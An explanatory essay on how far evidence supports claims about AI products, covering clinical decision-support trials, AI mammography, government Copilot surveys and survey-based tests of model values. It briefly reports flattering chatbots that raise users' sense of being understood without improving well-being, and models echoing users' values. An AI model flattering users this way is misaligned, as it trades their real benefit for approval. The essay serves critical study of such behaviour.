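A claim about comfort still needs a fair test, with a comparison group and questions for people who stopped using the product. Ibrahim and colleagues came close to this in a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom had 12 conversations with a chatbot about personal problems. Those with the flattering chatbot felt more understood by it than those with the neutral one, and the feeling grew over time. The company behind such a chatbot could reasonably advertise that it helps people feel understood, but not that the flattery improves their well-being, which did not differ between the groups.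 People with the flattering chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their conversations with other people (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale), a difference that a survey about the chatbot alone would have missed.

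## Evidence from deployed systems

Penda Health, a company that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built AI Consult, an assistant for its clinicians. Researchers have studied it with surveys, usage logs, physicians' ratings of medical notes, and a randomized trial that followed patients for two weeks. A product in ordinary use is rarely studied in so many ways, and these kinds of evidence support quite different claims.

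Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine instead of a medical degree. While a clinical officer fills in the patient's electronic record, AI Consult sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and displays a colored signal. Green means no concerns, and yellow offers advice the clinician can choose to open. Red produces a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge, though they can still reject its advice. In an example from OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), a clinician had diagnosed only tonsillitis, and AI Consult flagged that the patient's blood test also showed anemia.

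### Fewer errors in the notes

In January 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compares these clinicians' visits with those of clinicians without it. Penda spent the first month fixing technical problems, then seven weeks coaching clinicians to act on its alerts. The main results come from those seven weeks.

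OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to read the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The physicians did not know which clinicians had the tool. They rated four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

| Part of the visit | Fewer errors with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's history and examination | 32% | 22% to 41% |
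| Choice of tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. The tool therefore prevented a treatment error in roughly one visit out of 14, but about half of the visits with the tool still contained one.

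Both the paper and OpenAI's announcement give the study's size as 39,849 visits, but the two groups reported in the paper add up to 39,579. The difference looks like a typing error, with 20,859 in place of 20,589, and does not affect the results. More importantly, the error rates come from only the 5,666 visits that physicians rated, so the headline number makes the evidence seem larger than it is.

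According to the announcement, all clinicians with the tool who answered a survey said it helped them improve care, and 75% called the effect "substantial". Only 36 of the 57 answered. Clinicians also gave a thumbs-up to about 95% of the AI responses they rated, but they rated only one in eight.

OpenAI paid for the study, advised on the tool's development, chose the physicians and helped with the analysis. Seventeen of the paper's 18 authors work for OpenAI or Penda. Random assignment and blinded ratings make it hard for a sponsor to bias the result, so the funding is not a good reason to dismiss it. But the two companies also decided what to measure, and reducing errors on paper was a much easier target than improving patients' health.

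AI Consult reads the same notes as the physicians and flags missing information. If a clinician asks about a cough but doesn't write down the answer, the notes contain an error that the clinician can fix by adding a sentence. By the end of the study, notes in the AI group were about a fifth longer. The largest improvement was in history-taking, most plausibly because of better record-keeping. Better record-keeping is a weaker explanation for the drop in wrong prescriptions, since clinicians had to choose a different drug.

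The physicians also disagreed a lot about what counted as an error. When two of them rated the same visit for treatment errors, their agreement scored 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Disagreement like this tends to make real differences look smaller, so the tool's effect on the notes could be larger than the study found.

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, and about 39% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the non-AI group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. If the physicians judged the rate of treatment errors correctly, most of these errors did not stop patients from feeling better within about a week. Many of Penda's patients have infections that clear up regardless of the clinician's treatment plan.

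### A trial that followed patients

Penda's clinics then took part in a trial with a more demanding outcome measure. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. They enrolled 9,691 patients and analyzed results for 9,347.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and six Kenyan family physicians then judged the possible failures. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

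The trial was more independent of the companies than the earlier study. The Gates Foundation paid for it. OpenAI had no role in the design or analysis, although it had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the comparison group. The odds of failure, which are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not, were therefore about 8% higher with AI Consult before any adjustment. But the trial's main estimate, which adjusts for differences between clinics and between clinicians, is an odds ratio of 0.77, meaning that the odds were 23% lower with AI Consult.

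Both calculations can be correct. In an invented example with two clinics, Clinic A treats sicker patients, and most of the clinicians who have the tool work there.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) | 60 of 3,000 (2%) |
| Both clinics | 105 of 4,000 (2.6%) | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

In an example of Simpson's paradox, the tool prevents a quarter of the failures at each clinic, but the failure rate across all the clinics combined is slightly higher with the tool than without it.

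The real trial had a similar imbalance. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the comparison group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. The earlier rollout had split the clinicians evenly within each clinic, but the trial apparently did not. If failures were more common at the clinics with more AI patients, the raw rates would make the tool look worse than it was. A few clinicians with unusually many failures could have the same effect. Agweyu and colleagues don't state the cause, but imbalances like these are the likely explanation.

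The adjusted estimate is the better guide to the tool's effect because it mostly compares patients at the same clinic and was the trial's primary analysis. It is still too imprecise to show a benefit. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher odds.

### "23% fewer failures"

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" and adds in the same sentence that the decrease was not statistically significant, which an advertisement would probably leave out.

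This trial would not adequately substantiate an advertisement claiming "23% fewer treatment failures." Readers would take the number as an established result, but the trial's results are also consistent with the tool having no effect. Readers would probably also assume that fewer patients in the AI group had treatment failures, when in fact more did (102 against 94). Adding "adjusted" in small type would not help much, since few readers would guess that the adjustment reversed the direction of the result.

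The trial of AI Consult was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. The result makes an effect that large unlikely, but a smaller benefit is still possible. The best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. AI Consult costs 4 cents per patient to run, so preventing 5 failures per 1,000 would be well worth it.

Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The article doesn't say how large a difference he meant. Under the usual sample-size formula, detecting the trial's own best estimate, a drop from 2.0% to 1.5%, takes about 22,000 patients, or 32,000 with the trial's allowance for clustering. He probably meant a smaller effect or rarer outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting modest differences in rare events would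 take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial because of the cost and logistics.

The trial may also have underestimated the benefit of introducing AI Consult at a clinic that has never had it. It began four days after the earlier rollout ended, in the same network, so some clinicians in the comparison group had probably just spent weeks using the tool. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with AI Consult triggered fewer red alerts over time, which suggests they were learning from it. If clinicians in the comparison group retained what they had learned, the two groups differed less than they would have at a clinic new to the tool.

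A claim that AI Consult is safe also needs qualification. The trial's abstract says that the assistance "was safe", and the physicians who reviewed the serious incidents did not blame the tool for any of them. But only 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the comparison group died or went to hospital, and the confidence interval includes almost double the odds of these outcomes with AI Consult. The paper cautions against treating the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety.

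### Better notes and equally satisfied patients

The trial confirmed that AI Consult improves notes. The family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the AI group better on diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the record, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for each. The University of Birmingham, where several of the researchers work, leads with this result in *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, though it states directly below the headline that patient outcomes did not differ significantly.

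One reason notes can improve while outcomes stay similar is that the software let clinicians copy parts of the AI's suggestions into the record. A treatment plan could therefore improve on paper without the patient receiving different care. The trial mostly found no difference in the specific decisions it examined. For example, clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients in the AI group and 79% in the comparison group, a difference within the range of chance.

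Clinicians also didn't always take the advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians had followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases, partly in 57%, and not at all in 23%. Only 2% of patients had a treatment failure, so even good advice couldn't have prevented many.

One clinician's experience can still be persuasive. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. AI Consult prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and sent him to a specialist, who diagnosed a heart defect. If her account is accurate, the tool probably caught something important that she would have missed. This is good evidence for a claim about what AI Consult *can* do, but it doesn't show how often this happens, or how often an alert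 wastes time in a clinic where Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour. She finds the recommendations helpful about half the time.

Patients were equally satisfied in both groups, with a median rating of 4 out of 5. This is unsurprising, because they never saw the AI's screen and couldn't easily tell whether their diagnosis was right. The 2025 study gives another reason not to treat satisfaction as a proxy for good care. Patients whom clinicians had given inappropriate medications were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones). Some of them may have wanted an antibiotic they didn't need and been satisfied when they got it.

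Penda could reasonably advertise that its assistant helps clinicians write better notes. A claim that it saves money is more doubtful. Patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less each on antibiotics, which is more than the 4 cents it costs to run the model. But the researchers thought of this comparison after the trial, and the 4 cents doesn't include the cost of building the software or supporting its users.

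### A screening claim that held up

AI-supported breast screening has produced a stronger claim. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the standard method, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

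| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from an earlier analysis of the same trial. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, the AI method also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

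The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. Radiologists overlooked some of these tumors, and others grew quickly after the screening. The researchers had decided in advance that the AI method would count as "no worse" if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The method passed narrowly because the upper end of that interval was just under the 20% limit.

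A hospital could therefore claim that this system lets radiologists do much less reading without a large increase in missed cancers. A claim that it *prevents* interval cancers would fail for the same reason as the claim of "23% fewer failures". ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12% in the years following", but the confidence interval includes the possibility of no reduction.

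The higher detection rate is also hard to interpret. With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or some may be tumors that would never have caused harm, and treating those harms patients. The expert panel considers early detection the more likely explanation because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Results from later screenings could help settle the question.

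The claim about workload did better than the claims about AI Consult partly because it was easier to support. Sweden already had a good screening method, so researchers could show a benefit by matching that method's results with less work. They also counted the readings instead of asking radiologists how much time they had saved. Ruling out a 20% increase in an outcome that affects fewer than two women in 1,000 still took a trial more than ten times the size of Penda's.

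### Did Copilot save civil servants 26 minutes a day?

In late 2024, the UK government gave 20,000 civil servants access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant whose advertising the NAD reviewed. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year. In a statement published by UK Parliament (2025), a minister credited the experiment with a "robust methodology" and said that AI tools were "liberating civil servants".

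The 26-minute figure came from a survey. Users picked a range for their daily time savings, from less than five minutes to more than an hour, and the researchers averaged the midpoints. The researchers did not time any work, and the survey had no comparison group. The report does advise readers to consider other research on the value of self-reported time savings.

About 36% of the 20,000 people answered. If everyone else saved no time, the average saving would be about 9 minutes a day. That assumption is surely too pessimistic, but it shows how much the figure depends on whether the people who answered were typical.

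The Department for Business and Trade, one of the participating departments, reached a much less enthusiastic conclusion. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) found that 72% of respondents were satisfied with the assistant and that it saved small amounts of time on most tasks, but found no evidence that these savings had made anyone more productive.

The department asked nearly all of its 1,000 licence holders to spend a week keeping a diary of the tasks they did with Copilot, recording how long each one took and how long it would have taken without it. About a third returned one, and the department analyzed 300 diaries. It counted the time spent on a task as a loss if people threw away what Copilot produced or did the task only because they had Copilot. For example, if someone spent 10 minutes generating a picture for a presentation that would otherwise have had none, the department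 recorded 10 minutes lost. A simple survey would have recorded 50 minutes saved if the person estimated that drawing the picture would have taken an hour.

This may partly explain why the two reports differ on particular tasks. The cross-government survey found savings of 9 minutes on tasks such as scheduling meetings, while the department found that scheduling took longer with Copilot. However, the department's diaries included only 14 cases of scheduling.

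The department also observed 11 people, six with Copilot and five without, doing short tasks such as summarizing information and making slides. An analyst scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that people with Copilot made slides more than seven minutes faster, but that the slides were worse and needed correcting. A company could truthfully advertise the time saved and leave managers to discover the corrections later. With only 11 people, though, one quick worker or one poor presentation could have changed the result.

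The department's conclusion is also easy to overstate, because the evaluation did not find a productivity gain but did not show that there was none. The department had no good measure of productivity and relied partly on asking six colleagues without Copilot whether they had noticed an improvement. They had not, but they might not have noticed if a colleague finished half an hour earlier.

A third evaluation, by the Department for Work and Pensions, did survey people without the assistant, collecting responses from 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 other staff. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports an average saving of 19 minutes a day. The comparison group makes this figure more credible than one from users alone. However, according to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*, the department did not allocate licences at random and had no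 data from before the trial, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

Administrative records could provide a better test. If Copilot saves people 13 days a year, a department should be able to find some trace of this, such as less overtime in the payroll or more completed cases per person. A study of such records would still need similar teams without Copilot for comparison. It could also miss real benefits, since people might use the time they saved to check their work more carefully or leave on time.

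### What usage logs can show

Software companies have detailed records of who uses their products and how often, and they sometimes present high usage as evidence of benefit. But usage figures depend on what counts as use. The Government Digital Service reports that around 80% of licence holders were active Copilot users, meaning they had used it at least once in the previous 30 days. The Department for Business and Trade measured daily use and found that only about 30% used it on an average working day. Both figures could describe the same group of employees, and an advertiser would probably cite the higher one.

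Logs are useful for checking whether a claimed benefit is plausible. In the Department for Business and Trade, licence holders averaged 72 Copilot actions each over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. To save the 26 minutes a day reported in the cross-government survey, they would have to save about 23 minutes per action. This is possible when Copilot summarizes a long meeting, but not when it corrects a sentence. The survey's respondents may have been heavier users, since 39% of them said they used Copilot several times a day. If so, the 26 minutes should not be applied to everyone with a licence.

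A log can also show that a product isn't working because people ignore it. Penda ran AI Consult silently for clinicians who didn't have access to it, recording the alerts they would have seen, so it could compare them with clinicians who had the tool. During the first month of the rollout, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, and the physicians' ratings showed no clear reduction in treatment errors. After Penda began coaching, the rate of unresolved alerts fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed around 40% among the others, and treatment errors fell too.

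In this case, the logs were a reasonable guide to the quality of the notes but much less informative about any particular visit. Physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where AI Consult's last treatment signal was red, but also in 34% of visits where it was green.

Penda also told each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. This probably encouraged clinicians to take the alerts seriously, but it also gave them a reason to clear the red signal, which they could sometimes do by adding a sentence to the notes.

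## Survey comparisons between a model's answers and a population's values

Suppose a company advertises that its assistant "reflects the values of Brazil". Researchers usually test representation claims like this by comparing a model's answers to survey questions with people's answers.

Many of these comparisons use the World Values Survey. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the survey's interviewers have questioned people in more than 100 countries since 1981, mostly face to face, about subjects including religion, family, work and politics. Other comparisons use polls by the Pew Research Center, an American research organization. In both cases, specialists have already checked the questions and people have already answered them. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) argues that standardized surveys remain the best basis for comparing countries, because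 records of speech or everyday behavior don't yet cover enough countries in a comparable form.

### From answers to a score

Much of this research follows a method that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's polls of Americans, a set they called OpinionQA, and recorded the probability that each model would begin its answer with A, B and so on. If a model had an 80% probability of answering A and 20% of answering B, they treated its opinion as an 80/20 split. They compared this split with the answers of Americans as a whole and of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65.

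*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of 2,556 questions from Pew and the World Values Survey. The researchers tested one model from Anthropic, where they worked. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries.

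Both papers reduce the comparison to a score between 0 and 1, but they use different formulas. GlobalOpinionQA's formula starts from the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let pᵢ be the share of the model's answers that go to option i, qᵢ the share of people's answers, and mᵢ the average of the two:

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

The Jensen–Shannon *distance* is the square root of this divergence. Both are 0 when the model and the population split identically across the answer options, and 1 when they have no answers in common. Subtracting either from 1 gives a similarity score.

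Suppose a population splits 50/50 on a yes-or-no question and the model splits 80/20. The average is 65/35, so:

JSD = ½ × [0.8 log₂(0.8/0.65) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.35)] + ½ × [0.5 log₂(0.5/0.65) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.35)] ≈ 0.073

One minus the divergence is about 0.93. The distance is √0.073, or about 0.27, so one minus the distance is about 0.73. A company could advertise a 93% match or a 73% match from the same answers, and would probably choose the higher figure.

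Researchers abbreviate both the Jensen-Shannon distance and the Jensen-Shannon divergence as JSD, so the two are easy to confuse. Durmus and colleagues use the distance but don't state the logarithm's base, and natural logarithms would raise the 0.73 to 0.77. *CultureBank* (2024), which tests models on the same dataset, also uses the distance. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, uses the divergence. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) uses the distance in base 2 on selected GlobalOpinionQA questions, and warns that its values aren't comparable with other evaluations on that dataset.

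OpinionQA uses a third measure, the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for the order of the options. Suppose everyone in a population answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always answers "a fair amount" scores 0.67, and one that always answers "not at all" scores 0. Both models score 0 on the two Jensen–Shannon measures, although the first model's answer is closer to the population's.

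| Measure | Score for 80/20 against 50/50 | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| One minus Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.93 | *Mind the Gap* (reports the divergence itself) |
| One minus Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.73 | Durmus and colleagues; *CultureBank* |
| One minus scaled Wasserstein distance | 0.70 | Santurkar and colleagues |

The choice of measure also affects how much rare opinions count. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found that models' answers looked close to those of human experts under the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but most looked far off under a chi-square measure, which heavily penalizes errors on options that few people choose. If 2% of a population choose an option and the model never does, one minus the divergence is still 0.99, so a high score may not justify a claim that the model represents everyone.

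A score such as 0.7 is easier to interpret alongside a human comparison. For example, Santurkar and colleagues found that each of their 60 groups of people had opinions closer to those of Americans overall than any of the nine models did.

### A perfect match that agrees with neither side

Suppose half of a country's people want shops to close on Sundays and half don't. A model that gives each answer half the time matches the country perfectly, so its score (one minus the distance) is 1. Its score against either half alone is only 0.44, and anyone who asks it the question has an even chance of getting an answer they disagree with.

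A model's score can even fall when the model agrees with more people. In the next table, 60% of the population answer yes and 40% answer no.

| Model's answers | One minus distance | Chance of agreeing with a randomly chosen person |
|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 0.51 | 60% |
| Yes 60% of the time | 1.00 | 52% |
| Yes 50% of the time | 0.91 | 50% |

It isn't obvious which column a company should care about. A model that always gives the majority's answer agrees with the most people, but its answers don't show that anyone disagrees. Santurkar and colleagues found this pattern in text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that typically assigned more than 99% probability to one option. Its answers matched the most common view among liberals but not the range of views liberals hold.

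A coin toss, shown in the last row of the table, scores 0.91 against this population but only 0.62 against one that splits 90/10, so it appears to share the values of the evenly divided population. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that models spread their answers fairly evenly whatever the question, and so seemed most aligned with groups whose opinions were evenly divided. This may explain an odd result in OpinionQA, where ada, one of the smallest models, scored higher than the other eight for every income group and every political ideology.

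Models' answers can also drift toward the middle of a scale. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models' answers for different countries were close together and near the midpoint on almost every dimension. Such a model looks accurate for any country near the middle. A sensible precaution is to check whether the model matches human answers better than answers generated without a model, as *RADIUS* (2026) does with uniform, random and bell-shaped distributions. The bell-shaped distribution consistently came closest to the human answers, so it is the strongest baseline of the three.

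Scores that treat each question separately also miss how people's views on different questions are related. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) measured whether four small models reproduced such patterns. One model from the French company Mistral matched average American answers about as closely as Western countries match each other. But the correlations among its answers differed from Americans' by 1.62, while pairs of countries differed by only 0.64 to 0.95 on the same measure. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) also proposes checking these patterns before calling a model representative.

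### Forced choices and free text

Survey comparisons usually require a model to choose one of the listed options, although people rarely talk to chatbots this way. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined how this requirement affects models' answers to the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions and no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models, 10 had forced the models to choose.

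When the team removed that instruction, all ten models often failed to pick an option, and four never picked one. In a sample of these invalid answers, 63% gave arguments for both sides. Many users might prefer such an answer, but the test can't score it. The team also tried increasingly forceful prompts, including one that said the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die unless the model picked an option. The two GPT-4 models still gave few or no valid answers.

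Small changes in wording also changed the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the researchers asked for its "thoughts", and disagreed when they asked for its "view". Across ten near-identical wordings, its answers contradicted each other on 23 of the 62 propositions. Its overall position on the test moved further than the distance between Joe Biden's position and Donald Trump's.

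The researchers then asked two of the models to take a clear side in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions, and a Mistral model did so on 23. Neither switched the other way. This one-sided change suggests that the format pushes models toward agreement or disagreement, whatever the proposition. Free text is closer to real use, but rewording the request still reversed some answers.

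Human answers also change with wording, though Röttger and colleagues consider the models' instability much more extreme. They recommend testing a model in the setting where people will use it and limiting any claim to that setting.

### When the format matters more than the country

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether a model's match with a country is equally fragile. The Political Compass Test results don't show this, because the test is not a survey of a population. The paper gave five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions with human answers from 15 countries.

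Researchers reversed the order of the options in one test, and in another had models reply with either a number or the full text of an option. Neither change affects what a question means. On a scale from 0 to 1, the countries' answers varied with a standard deviation of 0.114, and the change in format often shifted a model's answers by more than that. A company could therefore, even unintentionally, make its model's answers look closer to or further from Brazilians' answers by reordering the options.

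Adding a neutral option can change the results even more. Earlier researchers had forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues also found a ranking of countries when they forced a choice, but when they added "no preference" to the options, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. The forced choices are therefore weak evidence that the model would treat nationalities unequally in practice, though the neutral answers don't prove that it would treat them equally.

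The team also instructed the models to answer as people from particular countries would. Even when software had optimized the instructions, the models' answers were on average almost twice as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. That comparison may be a little harsh, because the human answers appear to be country averages, and a single Brazilian's answers would also be far from Brazil's average.

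Durmus and colleagues found that such instructions can also overcorrect. By default, their model called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 0.8% of the time, compared with about 31% of Russians. When they asked how someone from Russia would respond, the figure rose to 73.9%. Asking the questions in Russian did not make the model's answers most similar to Russians'.

Even the method of selecting a model's words can change the conclusion. Language models assign probabilities to possible next words, and a program can either always take the most likely word or draw one at random using those probabilities. Libovický had models give reasons before each answer, then measured the average squared difference between their answers and those of Americans, where lower is closer. The Mistral model differed from Americans by 0.022 with random draws and by 0.188 when the program always took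 the most likely word. Americans and Britons differ by 0.009, and Germans and Iranians by 0.069. Depending on the method, the same model could therefore look like a fairly typical Western country or unlike any population in the comparison.

OpinionQA's method avoids random draws by reading the model's probabilities for the first letter of its answer. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports that these probabilities often don't match the answer a chatbot goes on to write. A company should test the written answer, since that is all users see.

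Khan and colleagues recommend preregistering the format of a survey comparison and having someone try to overturn the result by varying that format. They don't conclude that such comparisons are worthless. Libovický recommends letting the model give reasons, drawing dozens of samples, and reporting several measures. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three answer formats on OpinionQA questions and reports confidence intervals. These precautions take little effort. Most of the models in these studies are old or small. Newer ones may be more consistent, but a company would have to show this for its own product.

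### Stated values and chosen actions

A model's stated values may also fail to predict what it does. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tested this with 7,392 cases, which combined 12 countries, 11 topics such as health and religion, and 56 values such as equality and loyalty. For each case, a model stated whether it agreed with the value and, in a separate task, chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it.

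The seven models' chosen actions conflicted with their stated values in 14% to 19% of cases. The paper calls these gaps "alarming", partly because of the F1 score, which here focuses on cases where a model rejected a value. Average scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.56 across the models, and random answers would score about 0.3. Because the models approved of most values, their actions could match their stated values in more than 80% of cases even if they were inconsistent about the few values they rejected.

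Some of the conflicts may come from the test itself. A language model wrote the 14,784 actions, and human reviewers rated 88% of a sample as correct, so some actions may not express the intended value. In one conflict, a model rejected "social power" but chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines, which many people would call ordinary management. The study gives good reason not to assume that stated values predict behavior, but choosing between two written actions is still a kind of questionnaire, and it doesn't measure how a deployed assistant behaves.

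### Asking people which answers they prefer

Researchers can also show people a model's replies instead of comparing the model with people's survey answers. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers encouraged them to discuss their values or something controversial in some conversations. Participants saw up to four replies to their first message, rated each one, and continued with the model they rated highest. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations.

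No model suited everyone. In the US sample, even the most popular model would be the first choice of only 45% of people who saw it alongside three others chosen at random, compared with 25% by chance. Rankings also varied by region. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and one Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. These shifts may partly be noise, because rankings based on 100 people were unstable.

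This is more direct evidence about what users want than a match with survey answers, and it concerns the kind of text that chatbots produce. But the participants were English-speaking online workers, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. The researchers tried to match the census only in the UK and the US, so the sample can't support a claim about Brazil or any other country outside those two.

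People can also choose only among the replies they see. A person mourning a death might want a chatbot to mention their faith. If all four replies are secular, the data will record which secular reply they liked best.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured how common this problem is. The team, mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using samples that were nationally representative by age, education and other characteristics. Participants saw everyday requests to a chatbot and chose among four replies, three of which the researchers had curated to express different values. For example, some replies were more religious or traditional, while others emphasized reason and social change.

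People within each country differed widely in which values they preferred. Twenty-one models also answered the same requests in English, and almost all their replies were secular and focused on individual self-expression. Only 41% of participants' scores fell within the range that the models covered, though this does not mean that people would reject 59% of replies. The main analysis also excludes cases where participants preferred the fourth option, an ordinary reply from Meta's Llama model, so it may understate how many people are content with what chatbots already write.

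When the researchers asked a model to write four replies "that represent diverse values", the share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%. They used this approach to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons from people in the same five countries. A company adapting its assistant for Brazil could use such data to find out which replies Brazilians prefer. It would also find that Brazilians disagree with each other, so there may be no single way of answering that reflects "the values of Brazil".

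### Values in real conversations

Researchers can also look at what an assistant tells its users. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic, started with 700,000 conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in February 2025. The researchers kept the 308,210 that called for more than facts and used Claude models to label the values expressed in each. For example, if a user complained about a mismatch at work and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

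This produced 3,307 distinct values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Few surveys of human values would ask about these, which suggests that questions written for people miss much of what matters in an assistant's behavior. The values also depended on the task. "Healthy boundaries" appeared disproportionately often in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events.

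These are observations of a deployed system, so they avoid the artificial choices of a survey. A company could use them to support a claim such as "our assistant often encourages healthy boundaries when people ask about relationships". However, models from the same company did the labeling. Human reviewers judged the labels accurate 98.8% of the time, but the labels could still miss values that Claude consistently overlooks.

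The study also doesn't compare Claude's values with those of any population, which would be difficult because Claude often repeats the values its users express. If Brazilian users mention family more often, Claude's replies to them will probably mention family more often too. That could be good service, or flattery that people enjoy but don't benefit from. To distinguish between the two, researchers could give Claude identical requests in which the user reveals no values, and ask Brazilians to judge the replies.

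### Whether people want a model that shares their values

A model that reliably matches a population's opinions may still not benefit its users. If 70% of a country wrongly believe that crime is rising, few of them would want a chatbot to repeat the error when they ask for the figures. Santurkar and colleagues warn that a model that represents human opinions perfectly may also reproduce human biases, and they advise developers not to optimize blindly for the scores used in their study.

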